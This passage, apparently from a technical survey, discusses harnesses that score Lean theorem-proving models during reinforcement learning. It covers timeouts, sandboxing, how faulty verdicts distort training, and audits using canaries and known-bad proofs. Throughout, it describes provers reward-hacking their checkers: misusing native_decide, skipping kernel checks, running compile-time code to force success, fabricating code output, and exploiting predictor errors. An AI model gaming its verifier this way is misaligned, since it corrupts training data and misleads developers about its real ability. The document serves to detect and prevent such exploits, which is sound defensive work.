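The memory failure was even harder to recognize. When Xu ran `#print axioms` on all 439 released solutions, Lean reported "unknown constant" for two of the theorems. One had the false `apply?` proof, and the other was apparently `mathd_numbertheory_221`. Both theorems were missing from the environment, but only the `apply?` proof was wrong. The acceptance rule given earlier avoids this confusion because it checks that Lean returned a complete reply before it looks for the theorem.

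### How an unfinished check can become a success

The proofs above risk a false reject. A harness can also make the opposite mistake and reward a proof that Lean never finished checking. This short scoring function can do so in three ways:

```text
1  score(proof):
2    errors = empty list
3    try:
4      send(proof)
5      reply  = read_reply(limit = 60 s)
6      errors = errors_in(reply)
7    on timeout:
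8      write "slow proof" to the log
9    return 1 if errors is empty, otherwise 0
```

*A default value stays in place.* Lean doesn't respond within 60 seconds, so line 5 raises an exception and line 6 never runs. The exception handler writes to the log, but the list of errors is still empty from line 2, so line 9 returns 1.

*A killed process prints no errors.* Memory runs out, and the operating system kills Lean. Line 5 reaches the end of the output and returns an empty string without waiting for the time limit. Line 6 finds no errors in it, so line 9 again returns 1.

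*A late reply goes to the next proof.* Suppose proof A is correct but takes 70 seconds to check. The harness stops waiting after 60 seconds and sends proof B to the same process. Ten seconds later, the harness receives the reply to A at line 5 and treats it as the reply to B. B then gets the reward even if it is wrong. Each later proof gets the verdict on the one before it until someone restarts the process or the harness discards the extra reply.

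None of the sources cited here reports a Lean, Isabelle or Rocq prover pipeline that accidentally rewarded an unfinished check in one of these three ways. The delayed REPL replies described earlier show that output can arrive late, but nobody linked them to a wrong reward. Still, all three are ordinary programming mistakes, and a wrong reward of this kind would be hard to notice afterwards because the log would show a successful proof.

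The following version prevents all three, where `judge` is the acceptance rule from earlier:

```text
score(proof):
  send(proof)
  reply = read_reply(limit = 60 s)
  if reply is missing or incomplete:
    stop this Lean process and start another
    return inconclusive
  return judge(reply, ...)
```

Replacing the process is important because it may still be working on the old proof. Numbering each request and checking that the reply has the same number would also catch late replies, but the old process would keep using processor time and memory.

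It is safer to enforce the time limit from outside Lean. When Yang (2023) asked for a Lean 4 command that stops a tactic after a set time, Carneiro answered that there was none, and that code could not reliably catch the failure caused by the heartbeat limit. This was still unreliable in later versions. In *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, Qian (2024) wanted to test a proof search on thousands of problems with 51,200 heartbeats for each. The test code caught the timeout under Lean 4.13.0 but stopped with an error under 4.14.0.

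### What to do with an inconclusive verdict

Once the harness records unfinished checks separately, the developers must decide how training should use them. The main options are to score them as 0, retry them, leave them out, or give them more time in a slower queue.

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* provides the best evidence of how timeouts can affect scoring. With a 60-second limit, 870 of 24,576 proof attempts (3.5%) timed out. When the researchers rechecked these with a 600-second limit, 797 finished, of which 463 were correct and 334 were not.

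Of the timed-out attempts that the longer check resolved, 58% were correct, compared with 64% of the attempts that had finished within 60 seconds. A timeout was only weak evidence that a proof was wrong. Scoring every timeout as 0 would have rejected about 3% of the proofs known to be correct.

The simplest policy is to score a check that times out as 0. Under Xin and colleagues' 0-or-1 reward, timeouts presumably scored 0. The EPFL training settings list a penalty of 0.02 for a timeout, so a slow correct proof may have scored slightly below a fast wrong one.

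The policy works against slow proofs, many of which are long because every extra step takes time. But the slow step in `mathd_numbertheory_221` is a single `rfl`, while a long proof made of simple steps can be quick to check. A strict wall-clock limit could therefore favor a longer proof that replaces one slow tactic with several fast ones.

The EPFL researchers also trained the same initial model with limits of 60 and 13 seconds, then evaluated both versions with 180 seconds per proof. With one attempt per problem on miniF2F, the version trained with the 60-second limit solved 62.4% and the 13-second version solved 59.8%. With 32 attempts, the figures were 71.3% and 69.7%. Each limit had only one training run, so chance could explain part of the gap. The shorter limit cut the time to score 1,024 proofs from about 420 seconds to 90.

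Retrying a check helps if it timed out because the machine was busy. If a borderline proof finishes in half of its attempts, one retry raises its chance of passing from 50% to 75%. A proof that always needs 90 seconds will fail a 60-second limit twice, so retries reduce random errors but not the bias against slow proofs. Retrying after a heartbeat timeout is usually pointless unless the limit is higher the second time.

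The EPFL researchers retried timeouts once in their comparison with the Kimina server, but they don't mention retries for training. AXLE automatically retries after a worker crash or a network error. This is a sensible minimum, because such failures usually aren't evidence about the proof. A proof that repeatedly crashes its worker is an exception, and the harness should eventually stop retrying it.

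When a check does not finish, the harness can remove the attempt from training, so the model receives neither a reward nor a penalty. The EPFL researchers did this when they built their dataset of labeled proofs. They gave no label to the 507 of 81,660 attempts that ended in exceptions, 418 of which were timeouts.

Not counting timeouts against the model is fairer to slow correct proofs than scoring them 0, but it still doesn't reward them, so training continues to favor fast ones. A wrong proof also escapes the penalty if its check runs until the limit, so training could push the model from quick failures toward slow ones, which would waste computing time. A small penalty for timeouts discourages this, but it also penalizes slow correct proofs.

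**Using a slower queue.** A separate group of workers can recheck the unfinished proofs with more time and memory. This policy is the least biased against long proofs, but some bias remains. In the EPFL recheck, 73 proofs were still unfinished after 600 seconds.

The queue can delay training. At the EPFL rates, about 36 proofs in each batch of 1,024 would need a recheck, and about three of those would use the full 600 seconds. With 64 workers, all 36 could start at once, but the recheck would still take 600 seconds, compared with about 420 for the original scoring. Although most results would arrive earlier, reinforcement learning normally needs all the rewards before the next update. Expert iteration is better suited to a slow queue because the developers collect proofs between training rounds anyway.

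A small example shows how the choice affects the rest of a group. Suppose a model writes eight proofs of one theorem. Three are correct and fast, three are wrong, and two are correct but time out. Measured against the group's average, the three kinds of proof receive these scores (before any rescaling):

| Policy | Average reward | Fast correct proofs | Slow correct proofs | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
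| Score 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Leave out | 0.5 | +0.5 | No effect | −0.5 |
| Slower queue, both finish | 0.625 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 |

If a timed-out check scores 0, training discourages the slow correct proofs as much as the wrong ones. A retry would give the scores in the first row if both proofs timed out again, and those in the last row if both finished.

The EPFL researchers also tried replacing missing Lean verdicts with predictions. While Lean was running, one language model screened every proof, and a second examined only those that passed. When both models had finished, after about 90 seconds, the harness kept the Lean verdicts that had arrived and used predictions for the rest, more than half of the batch. Each training step took about 720 seconds instead of 1,050, and the final model solved 62.2% of miniF2F with one attempt, almost the same as after training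 with Lean alone.

The predictor accepted 371 of the 463 correct proofs that had timed out, but it also accepted 11.6% of the wrong proofs in a test on attempts with known verdicts. This policy deliberately rewards some unfinished checks, so it brings back false accepts even if Lean and the rest of the harness work perfectly.

More hardware makes the choice less pressing. The EPFL paper cites 640 processor cores for verification in Kimina-Prover Preview, and Xin and colleagues used thousands of cores for their tree search. The settings in the next table are not directly comparable, because some come from training and others from evaluation or speed tests.

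| Use | Time limit | Computing resources | Treatment of unfinished checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, evaluation | 300 s | Thousands of cores for tree search | Not counted as proved |
| EPFL prover, training | 60 s | 64 workers | Penalty of 0.02 |
| EPFL dataset of labeled proofs | 180 s per command | 64 workers | No label |
| EPFL comparison with Kimina | 60 s | 64 workers on 72 processors | One retry |
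| AXLE, test of compilation | 150 s | 8 requests at once | Counted separately |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, training | Not given | 640 cores | Not given |

An independent recheck also needs a policy for timeouts. In *AXLE*'s test of 1,000 requests, Comparator failed to finish 62 within 600 seconds. Its median time was 95.7 seconds, compared with 0.97 seconds for AXLE's own verifier. If a harness kept the original acceptance whenever the recheck timed out, a false proof that was slow to check could stay accepted without passing the stricter test. Treating timeouts as inconclusive avoids that, although it again disadvantages correct proofs that are slow to check.

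Most training systems can reasonably retry checks that fail because of crashes or network failures, and send timeouts to a slower queue if the training method can wait. If it can't, they can leave timeouts out with a small penalty. Scoring timeouts as 0 is acceptable when they are rare and the developers have rechecked a sample to see how many of the proofs are correct.

### Isolating the code that Lean runs

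A harness may have to stop a process for a more serious reason than a slow proof. A Lean file can define new tactics and run programs while it compiles, so checking a proof can mean running code that the model wrote.

In Jiang's thread, Xu pointed out that such code could run operating system commands and make the checker report success every time. Zhu thought this very unlikely because the training data had no examples of it. Alex Meiburg disagreed, arguing that the underlying language model must have seen Lean code that communicates with the operating system. Meiburg suggested that a model might first call Python to calculate a large number, learn that this works, and later use the same ability to change the test. Zhu accepted the criticism, but Meiburg saw no need to worry until a model had made at least one such call.

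Waiting for the first call is risky because the model may already have been rewarded for it. The FormalQualBench submission described earlier shows that running code during compilation is a practical way to cheat, although it only added an axiom and did not attack the machine. Keyword filters offer limited protection. For example, the EPFL harness rejects files that contain words such as `axiom` or `unsafe` but allows custom tactics and macros.

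A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can reach. For proof checking, it should start with a separate process for each proof, so that if one proof crashes Lean, the others can continue. Xin and colleagues, like AXLE's developers, ran each check in its own process inside a sandbox.

The operating system should enforce the memory limit, because code inside the Lean process may be able to change Lean's own settings. The limit also has to cover any other programs that the file starts, since one of them could use up the machine's memory while the Lean process stayed within its limit. Each proof should have its own limit, because if all checks share one pool of memory, the operating system may kill a small process to make room for a large one, and the harness will then mark the wrong proof inconclusive.

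The timer should run outside the sandbox, where the model's code can't stop it. When time runs out, the harness has to end every process the check started, not just Lean. A limit on the number of processes prevents a file from starting so many that other checks slow down and time out.

The sandbox should have no network access and no permission to change the harness, the official statement or the shared copy of Mathlib. AXLE blocks network access and prevents submissions from writing to the file system. A harness that needs a compiled file can allow writing to one temporary folder and delete that folder after the check.

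The verdict has to come from outside the sandbox, because the model's code can print whatever the harness looks for in Lean's output. The separate program that supplies the report for the acceptance rule should run there too, and read the compiled file without running anything in it. The harness then writes the verdict where the sandboxed process can't access it. If the sandboxed process ends without producing a complete compiled file, the verdict is inconclusive.

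## Working out what wrong verdicts do to training

Even a careful harness gives some wrong verdicts. The damage depends on how often the model succeeds and on whether it can repeat whatever caused the error.

### From error rates to false proofs

Let *p* be the share of the model's attempts that are correct proofs. The false-accept rate *a* is the share of wrong proofs that the harness accepts, and the false-reject rate *b* is the share of correct proofs that it rejects. The harness then accepts correct proofs at the rate (1 − *b*)*p* and wrong ones at the rate *a*(1 − *p*). The success rate that the developers measure, *q*, is the sum:

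*q* = (1 − *b*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

Among the accepted proofs, the share that are false is (1 − *p*)*a*/*q*.

Suppose a prover works on hard theorems and 1% of its attempts are correct (*p* = 0.01). The harness accepts 0.5% of wrong proofs (*a* = 0.005) and rejects 5% of correct ones (*b* = 0.05). Out of 100,000 attempts, 1,000 are correct, and the harness accepts 950 of them. It also accepts 495 of the 99,000 wrong ones. The measured success rate is 1.445%, and about 34% of the accepted proofs are wrong.

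| True success rate *p* | Measured rate *q* | False share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.75% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9.95% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 1.445% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.5945% | 84% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 100% |

Wrong verdicts do the most damage on hard theorems, where the prover writes few correct proofs and many wrong ones. With these error rates, accepted false proofs outnumber accepted correct ones once the true success rate *p* drops below about 0.52%. Reducing false rejects hardly helps. At *p* = 0.01, false proofs would still make up 33% of accepted proofs if there were no false rejects (*b* = 0), whereas halving the false-accept rate *a* would lower their share to 21%.

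*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* reports error rates for predicted verdicts that show the same effect. In one test, the predictor accepted 85.1% of correct proofs and 11.6% of wrong ones. Since 63.9% of the attempts were correct, only about 7% of the accepted proofs were false. In the paper's collection of attempts at ProofNet's textbook exercises, 9.0% were correct. With the same error rates, about 58% of the accepted proofs there would be false.

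The formula for *q* also shows why a rising success rate is ambiguous. The model may be proving more theorems, or it may be writing more of the wrong proofs that the harness accepts.

### What one wrong verdict does to a group

GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, turns each reward *r* into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* applies the usual formula to Lean's verdicts:

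*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the harness accepts only one attempt in a group of 32, the mean reward is 1/32, or about 0.031, and the standard deviation is about 0.174. The accepted attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174, or about 5.57, and each of the others gets −0.18. The formula uses only the rewards, so the accepted attempt gets 5.57 whether it is a correct proof or a false accept.

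More generally, if the harness accepts *k* attempts out of *G*, each accepted attempt gets √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and each rejected one gets −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)).

| Accepted out of 32 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 2 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 32 | 0 | – |

If all 32 attempts are wrong, a sound harness gives them equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the group. A single false accept instead pushes the model strongly toward a wrong proof. With *a* = 0.005 and independent errors, about 15% of groups would contain at least one false accept for a theorem that the model cannot prove. If the group also contains one correct proof, a single false accept lowers that proof's advantage from 5.57 to 3.87 and gives the wrong proof the same advantage.

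False rejects do the most damage on easy theorems. If all 32 proofs in a group are correct and the harness rejects one, that proof gets an advantage of −5.57. With *b* = 0.05, about 81% of such groups would contain at least one rejected proof. In a group that is half correct, a wrongly accepted proof gets an advantage close to 1, and a wrongly rejected proof gets one close to −1.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rare verdicts their large influence. Without that step, a lone success would get 0.97 instead of 5.57.

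### Errors the model can and cannot repeat

A wrong verdict can skew one update, but random errors partly cancel over the thousands of updates in training. A correct proof receives an average reward of 1 − *b* and a wrong one receives *a*, so correct proofs are rewarded more as long as *a* + *b* is below 1.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models how wrong verdicts affect GRPO. In the model, the average advantage of a correct attempt minus that of a wrong one is (1 − *a* − *b*)/√(*q*(1 − *q*)). When *a* + *b* is below 1, training still moves toward correct answers, but more slowly. When it equals 1, the verdicts carry no information, and when it is above 1, training moves toward wrong answers.

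For the prover with *p* = 0.01, the gap is 7.9, compared with 10.05 for a perfect harness. The signal is only about a fifth weaker, even though a third of the accepted proofs are false. Random false accepts have nothing in common that the model could learn, and the harness rejects almost all proofs like them.

Suppose two harnesses both start with *a* = 0.005. The first accepts each wrong proof with probability 0.5%. The second accepts every wrong proof that contains a certain pattern and rejects the rest. At the start of training, 0.5% of the model's wrong proofs contain the pattern, so both harnesses produce the same measured success rate and the same share of false proofs.

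With the first harness, any wrong proof gets an average reward of 0.005. With the second, a proof with the pattern gets 1, more than the 0.95 that a correct proof gets. Training therefore makes the pattern more common, and *a* rises although nobody has changed the harness. If the pattern works on many theorems, like the five lines behind the 99.83% score, it has a further advantage because every theorem reinforces the same text, while correct proofs usually differ from one theorem to the next.

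Most of the harness bugs described so far are repeatable, because Lean normally gives the same result for the same file. Timeouts on a busy machine and occasional crashes are closer to random.

An average also hides differences between theorems. If every correct proof of some theorem needs more memory than the harness allows, *b* is 1 for that theorem. Any false accept then pushes *a* + *b* above 1, and training on that theorem favors wrong proofs, even if the harness rarely errs on other theorems.

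### How false proofs reach later models

Expert iteration lacks GRPO's protection against random errors. It discards rejected proofs, so the many wrong proofs that fail can't outweigh the few wrong ones that pass. In the example with 100,000 attempts, the next round would train on 950 correct proofs and 495 false ones, treating them all as good examples.

The rules for choosing training data can make this worse. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a Lean prover trained with expert iteration and reinforcement learning. Its developers keep unsolved theorems for later rounds and drop those the model has solved on every attempt in two or more consecutive rounds. This saves computation, but it shifts later rounds toward harder theorems, where false accepts make up a larger share of the successes.

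In the parts of training that use tools, a theorem qualifies only if some but not all attempts have passed. A single false accept can therefore admit a theorem that the model has never proved. The developers then keep one solution per problem and prefer short ones with few tool calls, which would also favor a short exploit over a long correct proof.

In distillation, one model trains on the output of another. False proofs can then spread to a model whose own harness is sound, unless its developers recheck the data. The EPFL researchers, for example, combined several public collections of proofs with new attempts, and used Lean 4.15.0 to label 4.84 million programs as valid or invalid. They trained their predictors on these labels and released the labels for others to use. Such a recheck can remove false proofs that an older harness accepted. But if the new harness also accepts some false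 proofs, a predictor trained on its labels will learn to accept them too.

A later model can also inherit a habit through its weights, since many provers are trained from an earlier prover. Further training with a sound harness should weaken the habit, because the false proofs would no longer earn a reward. No source cited here traces a particular false proof from one model to another, so it is unclear how often habits are inherited this way.

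### Experiments with random errors

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained models with deliberately faulty rewards. Most used arithmetic, mathematics problems with a final answer, or short programs. Only the EPFL experiments used formal proofs.

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks and varied the error rates. Accuracy rose when *a* + *b* was below 1 and fell when it was above 1, as their analysis predicted.

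Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 programming exercises, using unit tests as the reward. They sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of attempts, redrawing the errors each time. With 20% of groups inverted, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with correct rewards, though the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The loss was about two points with 30% inverted and much larger from 40% upward.

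Inverting every verdict in a group is an unusually mild error because it reverses the advantages but keeps their sizes, so the correct groups outweigh the inverted ones on average. A proof-checking harness is more likely to misjudge individual attempts. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the verdicts on individual programs at a rate of 10%, the final score was 86.3%, compared with 88.3% when they inverted whole groups and 88.4% without errors. The 86.3% figure comes from only two runs.

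Other experiments changed the reference answers instead of the verdicts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of answers replaced, most results stayed close to those with correct answers. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science but got worse at 50% on graph problems. A Llama model got worse at 50% in mathematics and science.

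Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, disputed earlier claims that models can learn well even from entirely wrong answers. They rechecked a dataset behind one such claim and removed 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers; most of those removed were correct. Models trained on the rest were 8.5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than models trained on correct answers. They also corrected 372 of 600 database-query problems, and models trained on the original versions were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

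The studies disagree mostly about high error rates. With 10% wrong answers, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only about 1.5%, which is consistent with the more optimistic studies. A wrong reference answer is also more like a faulty formal statement than a harness bug, because it makes the checker reject every correct solution to that problem.

### Experiments with repeatable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and repeatable checker errors on the same task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. With a correct checker, training raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%. Random errors slowed training but barely changed the final result. The same was true when the checker rejected correct answers written in a common format, because the model learned to use another format.

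The most extreme test rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both eventually learned to do the arithmetic. This is encouraging for provers, since a model can often avoid a tactic that the harness wrongly rejects. But avoiding tactics does not help if the harness rejects every correct proof in some area of mathematics.

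Repeatable false accepts did more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also leveled off too low, but the model still did mostly correct arithmetic after the word. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The model wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

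The initial error rate did not predict these results. The checker that accepted close answers did more damage when it accepted only those on one side of the correct value, even though it then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. The initial frequency of the rewarded behavior mattered more, as did whether the behavior tended to accompany correct answers. Behavior that went with wrong answers led to collapse if it was common at the start and usually faded if it was rare.

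Egashira and colleagues also tried using the correct checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten fixed most of the damage in the milder cases, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. The faulty checker eventually accepted everything, so all attempts in a group received the same reward. From then on, the model learned only from the steps with the correct checker.

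Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that training can make a model less accurate even when *a* + *b* is below 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a false-accept rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format, so *a* + *b* was at most 0.65. The same answer to the same problem always received the same verdict. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% afterward.

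Cai and colleagues reached 31.9% in this setting with a correction that needs only an estimate of *b*. It replaces the usual advantages with weights of *b* for accepted attempts and *b* − 1 for rejected ones. Rescaling the rewards would not work, because GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the change. Prover developers could estimate *b* by rechecking a sample of rejected proofs with higher limits. But the correction uses average rates, so it can't identify the pattern behind an exploit.

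The EPFL runs that used predictions in place of missing Lean verdicts show repeatable errors in formal proofs. The researchers tried three predictors, later obtained Lean's verdicts for all attempts at three points in training, and measured how many wrong proofs each predictor accepted.

| Predictor | False accepts, step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 | miniF2F, one attempt, after about 170 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
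| Two language models in sequence | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% | 62.2% |
| One language model | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| Small classifier | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 48.4% |

The prover solved 53.8% of miniF2F before training, so training with the small classifier made it worse. The predictors did not change during training, so the increases in their false-accept rates must come from changes in the prover's output. The EPFL researchers consider the results for the two weaker predictors consistent with the prover exploiting their errors. A prover's remaining mistakes may also become harder to recognize as it improves, but that doesn't fit the small classifier, whose prover got worse while the false-accept rate approached 100%.

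A language model is much easier to fool than Lean, so we can infer little about ordinary harness bugs from these rates. But the experiment does show that a false-accept rate measured on saved attempts, such as the best predictor's 11.6%, can be far below the rate during training.

### Will a prover find any loophole?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues state that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, similarly predicted that a model will find any flaw in its checker if it explores enough, which would leave developers in a constant arms race. In the same thread, Jason Rute questioned whether there would always be flaws to find, because a small amount of heavily inspected code could do the checking.

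Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has written it. An EPFL training run had about 170 steps of 1,024 attempts each, or roughly 174,000 attempts. If an exploit had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt, there would be about a 16% chance of it appearing at least once in such a run. If the chance were one in 10,000, it would appear about 17 times on average.

An exploit's advantage also depends on how many other attempts pass. In a group of 32 where half the attempts pass, an exploit gets an advantage of 1, the same as each correct proof. On a theorem the model can't otherwise prove, a single exploit gets 5.57, and no correct proofs are reinforced alongside it. Exploits should therefore spread most easily on hard theorems. This would fit DeepSeek's 7B model, whose known exploits were mostly on PutnamBench, but there is too little evidence to confirm it.

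The documented cases vary widely:

| Model | Weakness available to it | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Model reported by Gittis | Kernel error that the check missed | All its proofs, after a sudden jump in score |
| EPFL prover with the small classifier | Predictor's errors | Predictor accepted nearly all wrong proofs by step 125 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | Missing error message in Lean 4.9.0 | Several PutnamBench problems |
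| LeanTree's prover | No kernel check in tactic mode | 12 false proofs, found by search without training on the verdicts |
| Kimina-Prover | `native_decide` allowed | 11 miniF2F solutions, no known false proof |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Missing error message in Lean 4.9.0 | None known |

The Kimina case is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. A harness that allows `native_decide` has a loophole, as the earlier "proof" that 1 equals 2 showed. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions, and all passed except the 11 that used this tactic. GasStationManager examined one of the 11 with help from OpenAI's o3 and found that the tactic only counted the elements of a small set. The model apparently used it for ordinary calculation.

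These cases are a biased sample because people report the exploits they notice, usually when a score looks too good or a published proof looks strange. An exploit that raised a score by one point could easily go unnoticed, and nobody has a reason to write about a model that never found a loophole. Most of the reports also lack training curves, so they can't show whether the exploit was spreading, stable or fading when training stopped.

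One training run without a reported exploit is also weak evidence that other models won't find one. Nobody has reported an exploit by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, but its 7B successor used one under the same version of Lean.

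## Testing the harness and auditing accepted proofs

The damage from wrong verdicts depends on the harness's error rates, which a team usually doesn't know. The team can estimate them before training by submitting proofs whose correct verdicts it knows. It has to keep checking during training because the model may start writing kinds of wrong proof that nobody thought to test.

### Proofs with known verdicts

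Correct proofs make a good first test, and Mathlib contains plenty of them. Yang and colleagues ran such proofs through lean-gym and found that it rejected 21.1% of them. The test set should also include the kinds of proof that earlier harnesses wrongly rejected, such as those with the symbol 𝓝, private helper definitions, or a slow step like the `rfl` in `mathd_numbertheory_221`. Each proof should run with the same file header, limits and scoring code as in training.

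Each wrong proof should target a different weakness. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, listed the exploits known at the time. They include changing the meaning of notation, skipping the kernel check, misusing `native_decide`, adding fake theorems with generated code, and making Lean drop a theorem. A basic test suite could look like this:

| Submission | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict differs |
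|---|---|---|
| `sorry`, `admit` or a failed `apply?` | Rejected | The harness overlooks placeholders |
| An empty file | Rejected | The harness treats a lack of errors as success |
| A correct proof under a different name | Rejected | The harness doesn't look up the theorem |
| The right name with an easier statement | Rejected | The harness doesn't compare statements |
| `+` redefined as multiplication | Rejected | The harness compares only printed text |
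| A declaration added without a kernel check | Rejected | The harness doesn't replay the file |
| A proof that cites the `sorry` in the problem file | Rejected | The harness checks only for new warnings |
| A harmless use of `native_decide` | Set by the team's policy | The list of allowed axioms doesn't match the policy |

Even the `sorry` test can catch a harness that calls the wrong tool. AXLE's `check` and `verify_proof` tools return similar replies, but Axiom Math's *check* warns that the `okay` field of `check` stays true when a declaration uses `sorry` or a forbidden axiom. A harness that calls `check` instead of `verify_proof` would pass every test with correct proofs and fail this one. Rute mentioned that AI developers occasionally post that they were surprised to learn `sorry` has synonyms, and guessed that they had found out when their training collapsed.

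Lewis's autograder has a format for such a suite. According to Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, an instructor can label each trial submission with the problem's name and the expected result, "passes" or "fails", and run them all with one command.

The team should repeat the tests after every upgrade. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* cites measurements in which Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 90% of miniF2F with an older version of Mathlib and 80% with a newer one. The drop could come from the harness or from outdated names in the model's proofs. If correct proofs written for the new version pass, the harness is the less likely cause.

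### Statements that must never pass

GasStationManager proposed adding "canaries", theorem statements known to be false, to the training set. If the harness accepts a proof of one, the harness is faulty. A variant uses both a theorem and its negation, so the team doesn't need to know which is false. The negation must apply to the whole theorem. If the team negates only the conclusion and the assumptions contradict each other, both versions have valid proofs and a correct harness would accept both.

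Rute doubted that canaries would work well for language models, because a model may not seriously try to prove something obviously false. Faulty benchmark problems could help, since they look like ordinary ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automatically checked 13 versions of five benchmarks and reported 79 cases in which concrete values disprove the theorem, though some are copies of the same problem.

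The researchers also ran what was in effect a small canary test, giving 20 unprovable statements to DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B. Neither model solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, the models solved three and two, respectively. The result is reassuring, but it is weak evidence against an exploit, because one that worked on 5% of problems would have a 36% chance of working on none of the 20.

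Canaries can also run during training. If 1% of a batch of 1,024 attempts are on canaries, the harness checks about 10 of them per step. At a false-accept rate of 0.5%, about 60 steps would give a 95% chance of at least one false accept. In group-based training, canaries use computing time but otherwise do no harm while the harness works, because every attempt in the group scores 0.

GasStationManager worried that if developers discard the models caught by a canary and continue with the others, they may select models that exploit the harness only on true statements. It is safer to stop and repair the harness after a canary catches a model.

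The problem files also need checking. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 199 uses of axioms or `sorry` in the benchmark ProverBench. If a problem file states its theorem with `sorry` and the model's file can refer to that theorem, the model can "prove" the problem by citing that theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the keyword `proof_wanted`, which states a theorem without adding it to the environment, and turning off Lean's automatic insertion of undeclared variables, which can hide a typo in a statement.

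### Crashes, timeouts and load

The team should next make checks fail on purpose. It can kill Lean halfway through a proof, cut a reply short, submit a tactic that never ends, and submit a proof that fills the memory. The harness should report each result as inconclusive. This is easier to test with AXLE, which returns `LeanTimeout` and `LeanResourceExceeded` as separate error types, according to Axiom Math's documentation. The autograder's documentation, by contrast, warns of "inscrutable errors" when memory runs out, so a team using it should find out what those errors look like before training.

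A test for late replies uses two proofs. The team sends the same process a correct proof that exceeds the time limit, then a wrong proof. If the harness accepts the wrong proof, it has probably used the late reply to the first.

A load test runs the same batch of proofs twice in different orders, once with a few workers and once with the full number. If a proof goes from accepted to inconclusive, the limits are too tight for a busy machine. A change from accepted to rejected is more serious, because it suggests leftover state or a reply matched to the wrong proof.

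The batch should contain many wrong proofs and several different headers, since mixing up the results of two correct proofs doesn't change either verdict. It should also group proofs into requests as training does. In the speed test in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, each of 10 clients sent the Kimina server up to eight proofs per request, and a harness could mix up results within a request even if it kept separate requests apart.

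### Warning signs during training

A sudden jump in the solve rate is the easiest sign of an exploit to notice, as in the run that reached 99.83% on miniF2F. Tracking several benchmarks separately helps, because DeepSeek's 7B model scored unexpectedly well only on PutnamBench. But an exploit that works on a few theorems can raise the score as slowly as real learning does.

The team can also count how often each tactic and lemma appears in accepted proofs. A lemma about cardinal numbers in a proof about matrices is worth checking, especially if the same lemma also starts to appear in algebra and number theory proofs. General tactics such as `simp` also become more common through legitimate use, so a rising count is a reason to read some of the proofs, not evidence enough of an exploit. The counts are most useful for theorems that the model has just begun to solve, where one exploit can account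 for most of the successes.

Another sign is a proof that doesn't need the theorem's assumptions. To test for this, the harness can delete one assumption at a time and rerun the proof. Some assumptions are unnecessary, but if a proof of a hard theorem works without any of them, someone should read it. *Aristotle* describes a related check that records which of the file's lemmas a finished proof needed.

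The prover in *NanoProof* (2026) has a simplifier that removes tactics one at a time and keeps the shorter version if the proof still passes. It is meant to produce cleaner training data, but with a faulty harness it would strip away everything except the exploit and add the result to the training data. *NanoProof* reports that the Lean REPL accepted invalid proofs and needed a correction. The same simplification is useful in an audit because it shows which lines get the proof accepted.

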